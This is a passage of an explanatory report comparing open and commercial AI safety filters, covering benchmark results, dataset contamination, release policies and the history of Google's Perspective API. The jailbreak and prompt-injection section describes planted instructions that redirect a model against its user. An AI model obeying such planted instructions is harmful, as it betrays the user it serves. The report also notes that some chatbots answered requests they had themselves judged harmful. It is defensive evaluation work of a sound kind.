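Replies need more care than prompts because a compliant reply can contain harmful information that the prompt only asks for, such as a poison recipe. Waibl and colleagues consider their set of harmful replies the most sensitive of their four test sets for this reason. Neither they nor Anthropic's crowdworkers could reliably judge whether technical instructions were correct, and many of the replies in the 2022 data may be useless. New data is a greater concern, because a strong model from 2026 is much more likely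 to get the details right. Jailbreaks are the main exception among prompts, since a working jailbreak is itself a tool.

### The people in the data

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that it might publish their conversations without their names, and warned them not to include personal details. It also removed any conversation that matched a filter for information such as addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers. The filter mattered because crowdworkers tried to extract personal information in 916 attacks. Some of what the chatbot produced was invented, but Anthropic could not check all of it and warned that some personal information may remain in the data.

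Each worker also has a number that stays the same throughout the dataset. Researchers can use it to identify workers who relied on templates, but any reader can use it to gather everything one person wrote. The privacy risk seems small for workers who were paid to invent attacks. It is greater for the real users who wrote 1,888 of the prompts in WildGuardMix, because people who ask a chatbot for help may reveal details about their own lives.

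Reusing datasets also benefits annotators, since every new collection exposes more people to unpleasant material. Anthropic's reviewers reported little distress, with an average of 0.31 for "upset" on a scale from 0 to 4. That figure comes from 49 survey responses by 15 people, who could skip conversations they didn't want to read.

### When a public test stops working

Researchers call it contamination when developers train on a published test set, whether deliberately or by accidentally collecting it with other public data. A filter trained this way can score well by recognising the test items and still miss new attacks.

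Some filters score much lower on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable filters on published prompts and on 145 created for the study. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% on the published prompts to 41.5% on the new ones, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. An IBM filter scored only 56.2% on the published prompts but fell less, to 49.7%.

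Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. Many of the published attacks are blunt, while the new ones often resemble ordinary business or research questions. One is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and letting it through is arguably not an error. The published group also appears to include several hundred harmless conversations, which most filters easily classify correctly, while only ten of the new prompts are harmless. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination.

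Waibl and colleagues' results also suggest that memorisation does not fully explain Qwen3Guard's performance. The model detected 94.9% of the harmful requests in their input test, although 60% of the test consisted of new handwritten or synthetic prompts. The new prompts were unambiguously harmful, unlike many of Young's. Qwen3Guard seems to detect new harmful requests when the harm is obvious but miss more of them when it is implied.

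*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A public detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts published after its release. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But the 200 prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful items are mostly direct requests, so a detector built to spot manipulative wording could miss all of them without having memorised anything. Young had counted JailbreakBench among the published sets, which can compromise it as a test of newer filters, but it can still be a fair test of a filter released before it.

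Scores can also be inflated even when the test is kept secret. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and the score fell to 94% after a different model paraphrased them.

Open training data makes contamination much easier to investigate. Anyone can check WildGuard's training examples for overlap with a test set. Outsiders can't do this for Qwen3Guard, so they can only guess from its scores.

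### Four ways to release a dataset

A developer with a safety dataset can publish it in full, restrict access, publish only identifiers with labels or scores, or withhold it. The identifiers are reference numbers for messages hosted elsewhere, so readers fetch the text themselves. The developer can list its own labels beside them, or scores from a closed service such as Perspective, Google's tool for rating toxic comments.

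| Choice | Main benefit | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can reuse the data and check the labels | The owner can't recall copies or control their use | Anthropic's red-team conversations |
| Gated access | Researchers can still inspect the text, and casual copying is harder | Someone has to review applicants, and one of them can leak the data | The BELLS-O test sets |
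| Identifiers and scores only | People who delete their messages also remove them from future downloads | The dataset shrinks over time, and synthetic prompts have no original to fetch | Labels for public comments |
| Withholding | Test prompts stay unseen, and harmful replies don't spread | Outsiders can't check the labels or build on the work | Llama Guard's labelled examples |

Gated access can be loose or strict. Rao and colleagues planned to ask users of WildGuardMix to accept terms of agreement, which discourages misuse but won't stop someone who is willing to lie. Vetting applicants gives more protection, but it can also exclude the independent researchers and small companies that benefit most from release. Gated access also gives limited protection against contamination. It keeps the data out of automated web collection, but filter developers are among the people most likely to apply.

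The best choice depends on what the data contains. Full publication seems right for most plainly worded prompts, because they are the part that later projects reused and are of little use to an attacker. Replies with potentially accurate dangerous instructions should be available only through gated access with real checks, or stay private. For messages from real users, publishing identifiers instead of the text is preferable if the original host still exists, and gated access is preferable if it doesn't.

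Deciding whether to publish test prompts is harder, because publishing them lets outsiders find mistakes in the test but also lets developers train on them. Young withheld the full attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how many of the 145 prompts deserved to be blocked. The owner of a test can avoid much of this problem by replacing the prompts regularly and publishing the old ones, except for any jailbreaks that still work. Outsiders could then check the labels, and developers who trained on the old prompts would gain little on the next test.

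## From Llama Guard to Qwen3Guard: open filters compared with commercial ones

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, nine months after LAION's moderation dataset, and many later open guard models share its basic design. Inan and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters. Such a model can already recognise a threat or a drug deal in many wordings from its general training. Meta only had to teach it which content a policy forbids and how to report the result, which helps explain why about 14,000 labelled examples were enough.

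Each training example is a block of text containing an instruction to check either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The correct answer is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until it reliably produces that answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so anyone who runs the filter can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and choose a threshold.

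Llama Guard's default policy has six categories, among them sexual content, illegal weapons and self-harm. Meta wanted developers to be able to edit this list without retraining the filter, so it had to stop the model from memorising the categories. During training, it deleted random categories from the list, and when it deleted every category that a message violated, it changed the correct answer to "safe". A drug charity could therefore remove the category on controlled substances and expect the filter to pass questions about doses, though it would still need to test this.

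Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", to this design. Developers can treat controversial messages as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). In BELLS-O, the independent comparison by Waibl and colleagues, the eight-billion-parameter version detected 94.9% of harmful prompts in strict mode but only 82.3% in loose mode. Two of the researchers had approved every one of these prompts as unambiguously harmful, so Qwen3Guard labelled about one clearly harmful prompt in eight as controversial. Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but those were equally clear-cut. Its false alarms would come on borderline questions, which the test doesn't include.

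Three other open filters come close to Qwen3Guard on the same prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian detected 93.1% of the harmful prompts. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, detected 92.9% in its Qwen-based version and 92.4% in its Mistral-based version. WildGuard, also a fine-tuned Mistral model, detected 92.5%. These four models each wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the harmless prompts. Several groups have thus reached similar results by fine-tuning open models of about the same size.

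Open filters from large companies don't always perform well. Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter successor to the original, detected only 70.4% of the harmful prompts. The smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma, with two billion parameters, detected 18.3%. It caught more than half of the requests about physical harm but none about hacking or privacy. Its score also fell by 6.5 points between two runs about six months apart, which Waibl and colleagues attribute mainly to a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A developer who downloads a filter can therefore get different results from the published ones without changing the weights.

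### What the commercial services return

A developer sends a text to a commercial service and gets back a verdict, scores, or both. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint scores categories such as harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Amazon Comprehend returns scores for seven categories, including profanity, insults and threats. Microsoft's older service, Azure Content Moderator, scores sexual and offensive language, while its Azure AI Content Safety rates the severity of hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. Lakera Guard checks for attacks on the chatbot as well as harmful content, and returns a flag based on a policy the customer can configure.

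None of these companies publishes the weights or training data of its service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) also compared the documentation of five services and found large gaps. Amazon and Microsoft gave no definition of hate speech, no performance figures and no advice on thresholds. OpenAI published some performance figures and tutorials, and told developers to choose thresholds carefully but didn't explain how. Google defined the categories of its Natural Language service but warned customers not to depend on the scores for "reliability or accuracy".

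The missing advice matters because a score of 0.6 for hate means little by itself. A developer needs to know how many hateful and harmless messages score above 0.6. If the company doesn't publish these figures, the developer has to label some messages and run them through the service to find out. The same is true of an open filter with poor documentation, but a developer using one can look for published tests of the same weights, whereas a commercial service may have changed since someone last tested it.

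### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues ran this kind of test between March and August 2024, sending more than five million queries to Perspective and the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four English datasets of hateful and harmless text. Since each service has its own categories, they picked the ones that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them.

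The table shows results, in percentages, on two of the datasets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long reader comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) consists of real posts in which the prejudice is often only implied.

| Service | Civil Comments: detection | Civil Comments: false positives | SBIC: detection | SBIC: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
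| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9 | 7.5 | 74.9 | 12.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 98.2 | 58.4 | 77.6 | 50.3 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 71.9 | 20.4 | 58.0 | 32.0 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 74.4 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 9.0 |
| Perspective | 79.1 | 3.3 | 45.0 | 21.8 |

Amazon's service did best overall on these two sets. Google's detected more hate, but only because it also flagged at least half of the harmless text. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments calls for some caution because the Google unit that runs Perspective also published that dataset.

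Implied hate was hard for every service to detect. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, Microsoft's service 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. The paper gives a miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI, but the 70.3% accuracy in the same table implies a rate of about 54%.

Some of the poor results came from the thresholds. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen sentence chosen at random, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Yet at the audit's threshold, it caught only a quarter of the hateful sentences, while wrongly flagging just 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more with a modest rise in false flags. The audit therefore probably understates how well some services could work for a customer who sets thresholds carefully, though it may accurately reflect how well they work for one who follows the documentation.

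To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues first replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, keeping the rest of each sentence the same. The word "gay" raised the hate score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.24 on average, while the broader term "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this experiment.

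They then hid words in different combinations to estimate how much each word had contributed to a wrong verdict, and reviewed 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by hand. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 15% of OpenAI's false alarms and 27% of Microsoft's. Others were slurs that members of a group used about themselves, or replies that argued against hate. The reviewers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging 10% of OpenAI's supposed false alarms to be hateful, so the error rates in the table are less precise than they appear.

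The study by Hartmann and colleagues is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults in a closed filter, but it also shows how much work that takes. Some services accepted only one query per second, and the word-hiding experiment alone took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft. Even then, the researchers could only guess at the causes. They suspect that the services miss hate against Asian and Latino people because the training data contain too few examples of it. If those data were open, as WildGuardMix is, a researcher could count the examples.

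The audit didn't include any open filters, so it can't show whether they are better. It also tested filters only as they were in 2024. OpenAI announced a new moderation model that September, a month after the last experiment.

### General models against dedicated filters

Early in 2025, researchers at CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, tested general-purpose models as an alternative to dedicated filters (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*). They asked six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether prompts were harmful, and compared the answers with the verdicts of four open-source filters and the commercial Lakera Guard. The test had 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. The title refers to AI researchers' observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

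Each system received a single score. According to CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, detection of plain harmful prompts and detection of jailbreaks each count for a quarter, and avoiding false positives counts for half. If $d_p$ and $d_j$ are the two detection rates and $f$ is the false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts, then

$$\text{BELLS score} = 0.25\,d_p + 0.25\,d_j + 0.5\,(1-f)$$

GPT-4 came first with 0.926, and general-purpose models took the first six places. The best dedicated filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. Meta's Prompt Guard came last with 0.646, not far above the 0.5 that a filter gets if it never flags anything.

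The result is weaker evidence against dedicated filters than it looks. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, flagged about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful requests. (The paper's main table appears to swap the headings of its two detection columns, but the breakdown by category shows which is which.) LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to spot attacks on a chatbot, not to judge whether a subject is harmful, so failing at the second job doesn't show that specialised training is useless. CeSIA replies that a filter in live use has to handle whatever arrives, which is sensible advice for a developer who plans to install just one. NeMo was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a carefully written prompt.

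Llama Guard 4 is a better test of the claim, because Meta built it to judge content. It detected about 63% of plain harmful prompts on average across 11 categories, compared with about 85% for GPT-4. Mariaccia and colleagues showed that a strong general model, asked a one-line question, beat the dedicated filters available to them at the time. But they did not test Granite Guardian or ShieldGemma, and Qwen3Guard did not exist yet.

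They also found that the general models often answered requests they had themselves labelled harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A developer could therefore make a chatbot safer by adding a separate check, even if the same model performs it, though this requires a second call to the model for each message.

### What changed in BELLS-O

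CeSIA's follow-up reversed part of this conclusion. In the November 2026 version of BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. For input moderation, they ran 24 systems on 1,400 prompts, 1,100 of them harmful. For output moderation, they ran 23 systems on 1,300 replies, 1,000 of them harmful. They repeated nearly all the runs five times.

For each test, the table shows the system with the highest detection rate and any others in the top five whose lower rates could be due to chance. Costs are in US dollars per 1,000 messages, checked one at a time.

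| System | Type | Detection | False positives | Seconds per message | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Open-weight filter | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open-weight general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | Open-weight general model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | 0.029 |
| **Output** | | | | | |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | Open-weight general model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | 0.014 |
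| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Open-weight filter | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Closed general model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | 0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open-weight general model | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.107 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | Open-weight filter | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.243 |

Dedicated filters now match the best general models at this task and are usually several times faster. GPT-5.2 is the only closed system in either group. Some systems flagged none of the 300 harmless messages, but their true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if one message in a thousand is harmful, Qwen3Guard would raise about 14 false alarms for every harmful message it catches.

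General models also vary a great deal as filters. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b detected only 61.9% of the harmful prompts and gave no usable verdict on almost a fifth of all prompts. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the same short question. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% of the input prompts correctly with that question and 84.5% with a longer one, while GPT-5.2 did best with the short one. The scores for some closed models therefore understate how well they could filter if a developer adjusted the question.

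### The commercial services in the same test

BELLS-O includes three commercial moderation services. OpenAI's endpoint detected 74.1% of harmful prompts, with 2.3% false positives. Azure AI Content Safety detected 52.9%, with 1.7% false positives, though this result comes from a single run. Lakera Guard detected 89.6% but flagged 20.3% of the harmless prompts. If one message in a thousand were harmful, Lakera Guard would, at these rates, flag about 226 harmless messages for each harmful one it caught. The Lakera figures are for its default policy, which customers can change.

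The averages for OpenAI and Microsoft partly reflect what the services are for. The table gives detection rates in per cent for seven of the 11 categories in the input test. Each rate is based on 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Kind of request | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | OpenAI endpoint | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 85 | 76 | 90 |
| Self-harm | 91 | 87 | 90 |
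| Sexual content | 100 | 68 | 93 |
| Physical harm | 98 | 95 | 74 |
| Hacking and malware | 99 | 90 | 7 |
| Privacy violations | 93 | 46 | 13 |
| Scams and manipulation | 93 | 38 | 26 |

Azure's service does about as well as Qwen3Guard on hate speech and self-harm, but it misses nearly everything about hacking, which is outside its four categories. It might suit a social network that wants to remove abuse, but a company that runs a general chatbot would need something else for hacking and fraud. OpenAI's endpoint has a similar gap for scams and privacy.

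Some of the prompts also count as harmful only under a policy that not everybody shares. One of the published examples of harmful sexual content asks how to avoid being recognised at an orgy. Many policies would allow an answer, so a service that lets this prompt through hasn't necessarily made a mistake. CeSIA kept most of its 2025 dataset private, but researchers can apply for access to the BELLS-O sets and check how many prompts are like this.

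Some services' results also changed between runs. Lakera Guard detected 7.8 percentage points more of the harmful replies than in a run about six months earlier, but its false-positive rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think an update by Lakera is the most likely reason. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful prompts fell by 4.3 points even though they had requested the same dated version of the model, and they could not find out why. With an open filter, they could trace most of the large changes to their own settings.

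### What an open filter costs to run

The cost column in the table of leaders overstates the cost of open filters for a busy service and understates it for a small one, because it assumes that a rented graphics processor checks one message at a time and never sits idle. If the processor handles hundreds of messages together, the cost of checking prompts with Qwen3Guard falls from about 13 cents per 1,000 messages to less than half a cent, so a large platform could check a million prompts for around four dollars.

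A small developer rarely has hundreds of messages to check at once. The processor in the one-at-a-time test costs $2.39 an hour to rent, or about $1,700 a month if rented continuously, however many people use the chatbot. OpenAI's endpoint is free. For a hobby project, the closed service may be the only affordable choice, even if it misses more harmful messages.

Smaller open filters narrow this gap. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard detected 92.7% of harmful prompts in strict mode, with 0.7% false positives, and it can run on much cheaper hardware. The cheaper hardware may help small developers more than another percentage point of detection from the best-scoring filter.

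### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks are still a problem for dedicated filters. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on 19,049 prompts from four datasets, including 1,945 harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones. They labelled these harmless to test whether a filter responds to the request itself or just to its disguise.

Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. The other four dedicated detectors, all open, each flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests. General models had far fewer false positives. The closed GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the jailbreaks with 15.9% false positives, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b detected 88.2% with 14.7%. The difference in detection is small, though too large to be chance, and GPT-5.2 cost nearly eight times as much per prompt.

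Whether it is wrong to block a harmless request written like a jailbreak depends on the product. A bank's chatbot loses little by rejecting every encoded message, but a tool for novelists or security researchers would lose more. Ordinary users seldom write like this, so the false-positive rates on these prompts are also a poor guide to how often a filter would annoy them.

Newer and larger general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms, not by catching more attacks. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral flagged 9.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 29.3% for the three-billion-parameter version, but it also detected fewer jailbreaks. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks that used one family of disguises. The other two also flagged most harmless requests in the same disguise.

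BELLS-O has no jailbreak scores for Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, PolyGuard and WildGuard, because Waibl and colleagues ran each dedicated filter only on the task it was mainly built for. A developer therefore can't tell from BELLS-O whether the best open filter for plain requests would also catch disguised ones. Young found that Qwen3Guard missed many indirectly worded prompts, which is a reason for doubt.

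Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will process, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. Detectors built specifically for this attack performed best. On 2,228 prompts from two public datasets, Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of the attacks with 14.4% false positives, while PIGuard, an open detector, caught 92.1% with 0.3% false positives. The difference in detection could be due to chance, and PIGuard's much lower false-positive rate would make it the better choice for most developers.

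The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% of the injections, but the comparison was unfair to it. The general models were asked whether a prompt was harmful, and many injections contain only harmless requests, so a model that correctly answered "not harmful" got no credit. On one of the two datasets, GPT-5.2 detected 96.0% of the attacks, close to PIGuard's 99.0%, so most of the detectors' lead comes from the other dataset.

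### When a filter and a test come from the same family

Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, scored 97% and beat every other system by a wide margin. Its score fell to 94% after Waibl and colleagues paraphrased the prompts that another Mistral model had written. Text from a language model carries small regularities of phrasing and structure, which Waibl and colleagues call a fingerprint. Part of Ministral 3B's score apparently came from recognising the fingerprint of a closely related model rather than the harm in the prompts.

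They trained another model to rewrite the synthetic prompts in a more human style. Only Ministral's score changed much. The rewriting changed only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, so a three-point drop overall means a drop of nearly nine points on those prompts. The original wording had given Ministral a large advantage, since the leaders on this test are two points apart.

On the final input set, Mistral's models do about as well on synthetic prompts as other systems' results would suggest. But the problem may remain in the output test, because a Mistral model also wrote all the harmful replies there. A different model paraphrased them, and there are no human-written replies to check the result against. Ministral 3B leads that test by only 0.3 points and has 6.9% false positives, so its first place deserves little weight.

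Claude models may have had a similar advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select the synthetic prompts, and its detection rate was 19.6 points higher on them than on the others. The gap for Sonnet 4.6 was 12.2 points. Any test that uses one company's model to write or select its questions can favour that company's filters, and readers can only notice this if the testers publish how they made the questions.

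### Where the lag has closed

At detecting obvious harm in single English messages, open filters have caught up with the closed systems that outsiders can test. Qwen3Guard matches the best closed general models in BELLS-O and detects far more harmful content than OpenAI's or Microsoft's moderation services across the full range of harms a chatbot encounters. PIGuard is at least competitive with Lakera Guard at detecting prompt injection.

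The comparison leaves out much of what a chatbot's filter has to do. It includes no conversations that turn harmful over several messages, no agents (models that use tools and act on a user's behalf), and no real traffic. Almost all of the content-moderation prompts are in English, so the results don't show whether PolyGuard works in 17 languages or Qwen3Guard in 119. The comparison also excludes OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Amazon Comprehend, which did well in the 2024 audit.

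Open tools have mostly caught up with commercial products at detecting plain harmful messages. They have caught up on jailbreaks only if the developer can afford a large general model. gpt-oss-120b comes close to GPT-5.2, but the small open detectors raise too many false alarms for a chatbot that should answer unusual but harmless requests. Nobody outside the companies can say how open filters compare with the ones that companies build for their own chatbots. For example, neither CeSIA comparison could include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

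## Perspective API: what depending on a closed tool cost researchers

Perspective, one of the five services in the 2024 audit, will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free moderation API for online comments. Researchers who study online abuse and language models came to depend on it, even though they could not inspect the model or keep a copy.

A website sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment that way, not how severe it is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

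*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women who had faced the Gamergate harassment campaign. To train the main model, Jigsaw had crowdworkers rate comments on a four-point scale. At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation. The New York Times also shared 16 million comments that its moderators had reviewed, and Jigsaw used them to build more models, including one that predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment.

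By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). VentureBeat lists the New York Times, Vox Media, OpenWeb and Disqus among its users. Some sites used it to warn people before they posted. AI Business reports that 40% of commenters changed their messages in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy.

In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to grade their language models' output and remove harmful text from training data.

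In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to falling demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and to its interest in new problems. It offers no direct migration support but mentions that other tools inspired by Perspective exist. Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the project.

### How researchers came to rely on it

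*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Hartmann had also led the audit of the five commercial services. The review groups the papers as follows.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
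| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so any error in its scores could affect their findings. The split between uses is approximate because Hartmann assigned the categories by hand, mostly from passages that mentioned the tool. A language model that checked the work chose the same category only 80% of the time. The total is probably too low, because the team could not get the full text of 57 candidate papers.

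Perspective attracted researchers because it was free, returned results in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. They could submit sentences without preparing them and request a higher quota when they had millions. It also arrived when companies and academics were looking for ways to detect abuse automatically, and in 2017 Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Google's name and the Times's use of the tool made it look reliable before anyone had tested it thoroughly.

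Once benchmarks included Perspective, researchers who wanted to compare a new model with published results had to use it too, even if a better scorer was available.

### Scores that did not measure what papers claimed

Some researchers used the toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, neither of which is the same as toxicity. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, and it can be politely worded. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. A study that used those scores to track incivility over time could have been measuring mostly something else.

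Jigsaw's definition had problems too. It requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let crowdworkers label a comment toxic for either reason. Toxic comments also don't always drive people away. In a field experiment that Hartmann and colleagues describe, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and real discussions contain far fewer. Suppose that a score $s$ is exactly right on the balanced dataset, so that 90% of comments scoring 0.9 there are toxic. If toxic and harmless comments each score as they did before, but only a share $p$ of all comments is toxic, then the chance that a comment with score $s$ is toxic becomes

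$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-s)(1-p)}$$

A comment that scores 0.9 has only a 32% chance of being toxic when $p$ is 5%, and an 8% chance when $p$ is 1%. Jigsaw published advice on thresholds, but a threshold that works on one collection of text can fail on another, and many papers don't report which one they used.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation didn't mention. Outside researchers reported it in 2023, six years after launch. Anyone who measured the toxicity of long posts before then might have scored only the opening paragraphs.

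### How silent retraining changed published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by resubmitting old texts.

They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then cut each sentence in two. To test a language model, researchers give it each first half as a prompt, have it write 25 continuations and send those to Perspective. One common measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

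The table compares the published scores with those from 2023 for the same texts. A prompt counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5. The figures for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, are for toxic prompts and come from a summary by Pozzobon (2023).

| | Published | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
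| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Expected maximum toxicity of GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, but their counts show a 46% fall. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a half-sentence that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while the scores for several prompts with obscene slang rose from under 0.25 to over 0.5. These were among the largest changes, so they may not be typical, but the new version was probably more accurate. The update harmed research because users could not tell which version had produced a score or go back to an earlier one. If a researcher in 2023 had scored a new model exactly as toxic as GPT-3 and compared the result with GPT-3's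 published score, the new model would have seemed 0.13 points safer.

Something similar happened on HELM, the Stanford benchmark, which ranked 37 language models by toxicity. HELM scored each model when it was added and kept that score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, 13 models had a different share of toxic outputs. That caused 24 changes of rank, because a model's rank also changes when another model moves past it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd, but no other model rose more than five places. The top of the ranking hardly changed, so a developer choosing among the least toxic models would have made much the same choice with either version.

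The problem also affected research on making models less toxic. The paper on one method, UDDIA, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later the same outputs scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the drop. The paper's scores for rival methods came from a 2021 study. When all the outputs were scored with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA did worse relative to its rivals than it had in the paper.

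Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but warned that it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that Jigsaw number the API's versions, that researchers record the date of every score, and that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts to rescore whenever they add a model. If the scores on that set change, the maintainers have to rescore everything.

They could detect the changes only because other researchers had published the texts their models generated. Where researchers had published only average scores, nobody could check the results. This kind of check will be impossible after the shutdown because it requires rescoring old texts with Perspective.

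### Measuring a bias without finding its cause

Word swaps like those in the 2024 audit can show that a closed filter is biased, but not why. Perspective's early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published this failure in 2018 and could explain it because it had the training data. Words for some groups appeared more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so the model had learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. To correct this, Jigsaw expanded the training data with Wikipedia articles that used the same words harmlessly. Rieder and Skop point out that the 51 identity terms Jigsaw chose for this work included no markers of social class.

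Other biases remain unexplained. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies that found Perspective flags African-American English too often and rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

The bias against African-American English could come from the raters, their instructions or the comments they rated. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the raters misread the dialect, Jigsaw should recruit people who speak it, but if the training data contained mostly hostile examples of it, Jigsaw should add ordinary ones. Researchers can't identify the cause by sending more sentences to the API, because all three can produce the same scores.

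According to Scientific American, Jigsaw published two datasets with over a million rated comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments. But it never made fully clear which data trained the production model, and it did not document who the raters were. For languages other than English, French and Spanish, Rieder and Skop found no information on the data or the partners who supplied it. Researchers who wanted to explain the high German scores therefore had almost no information to work with. By contrast, the researchers who audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset could read the preferred replies and see what was wrong with them.

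### One tool as both filter and examiner

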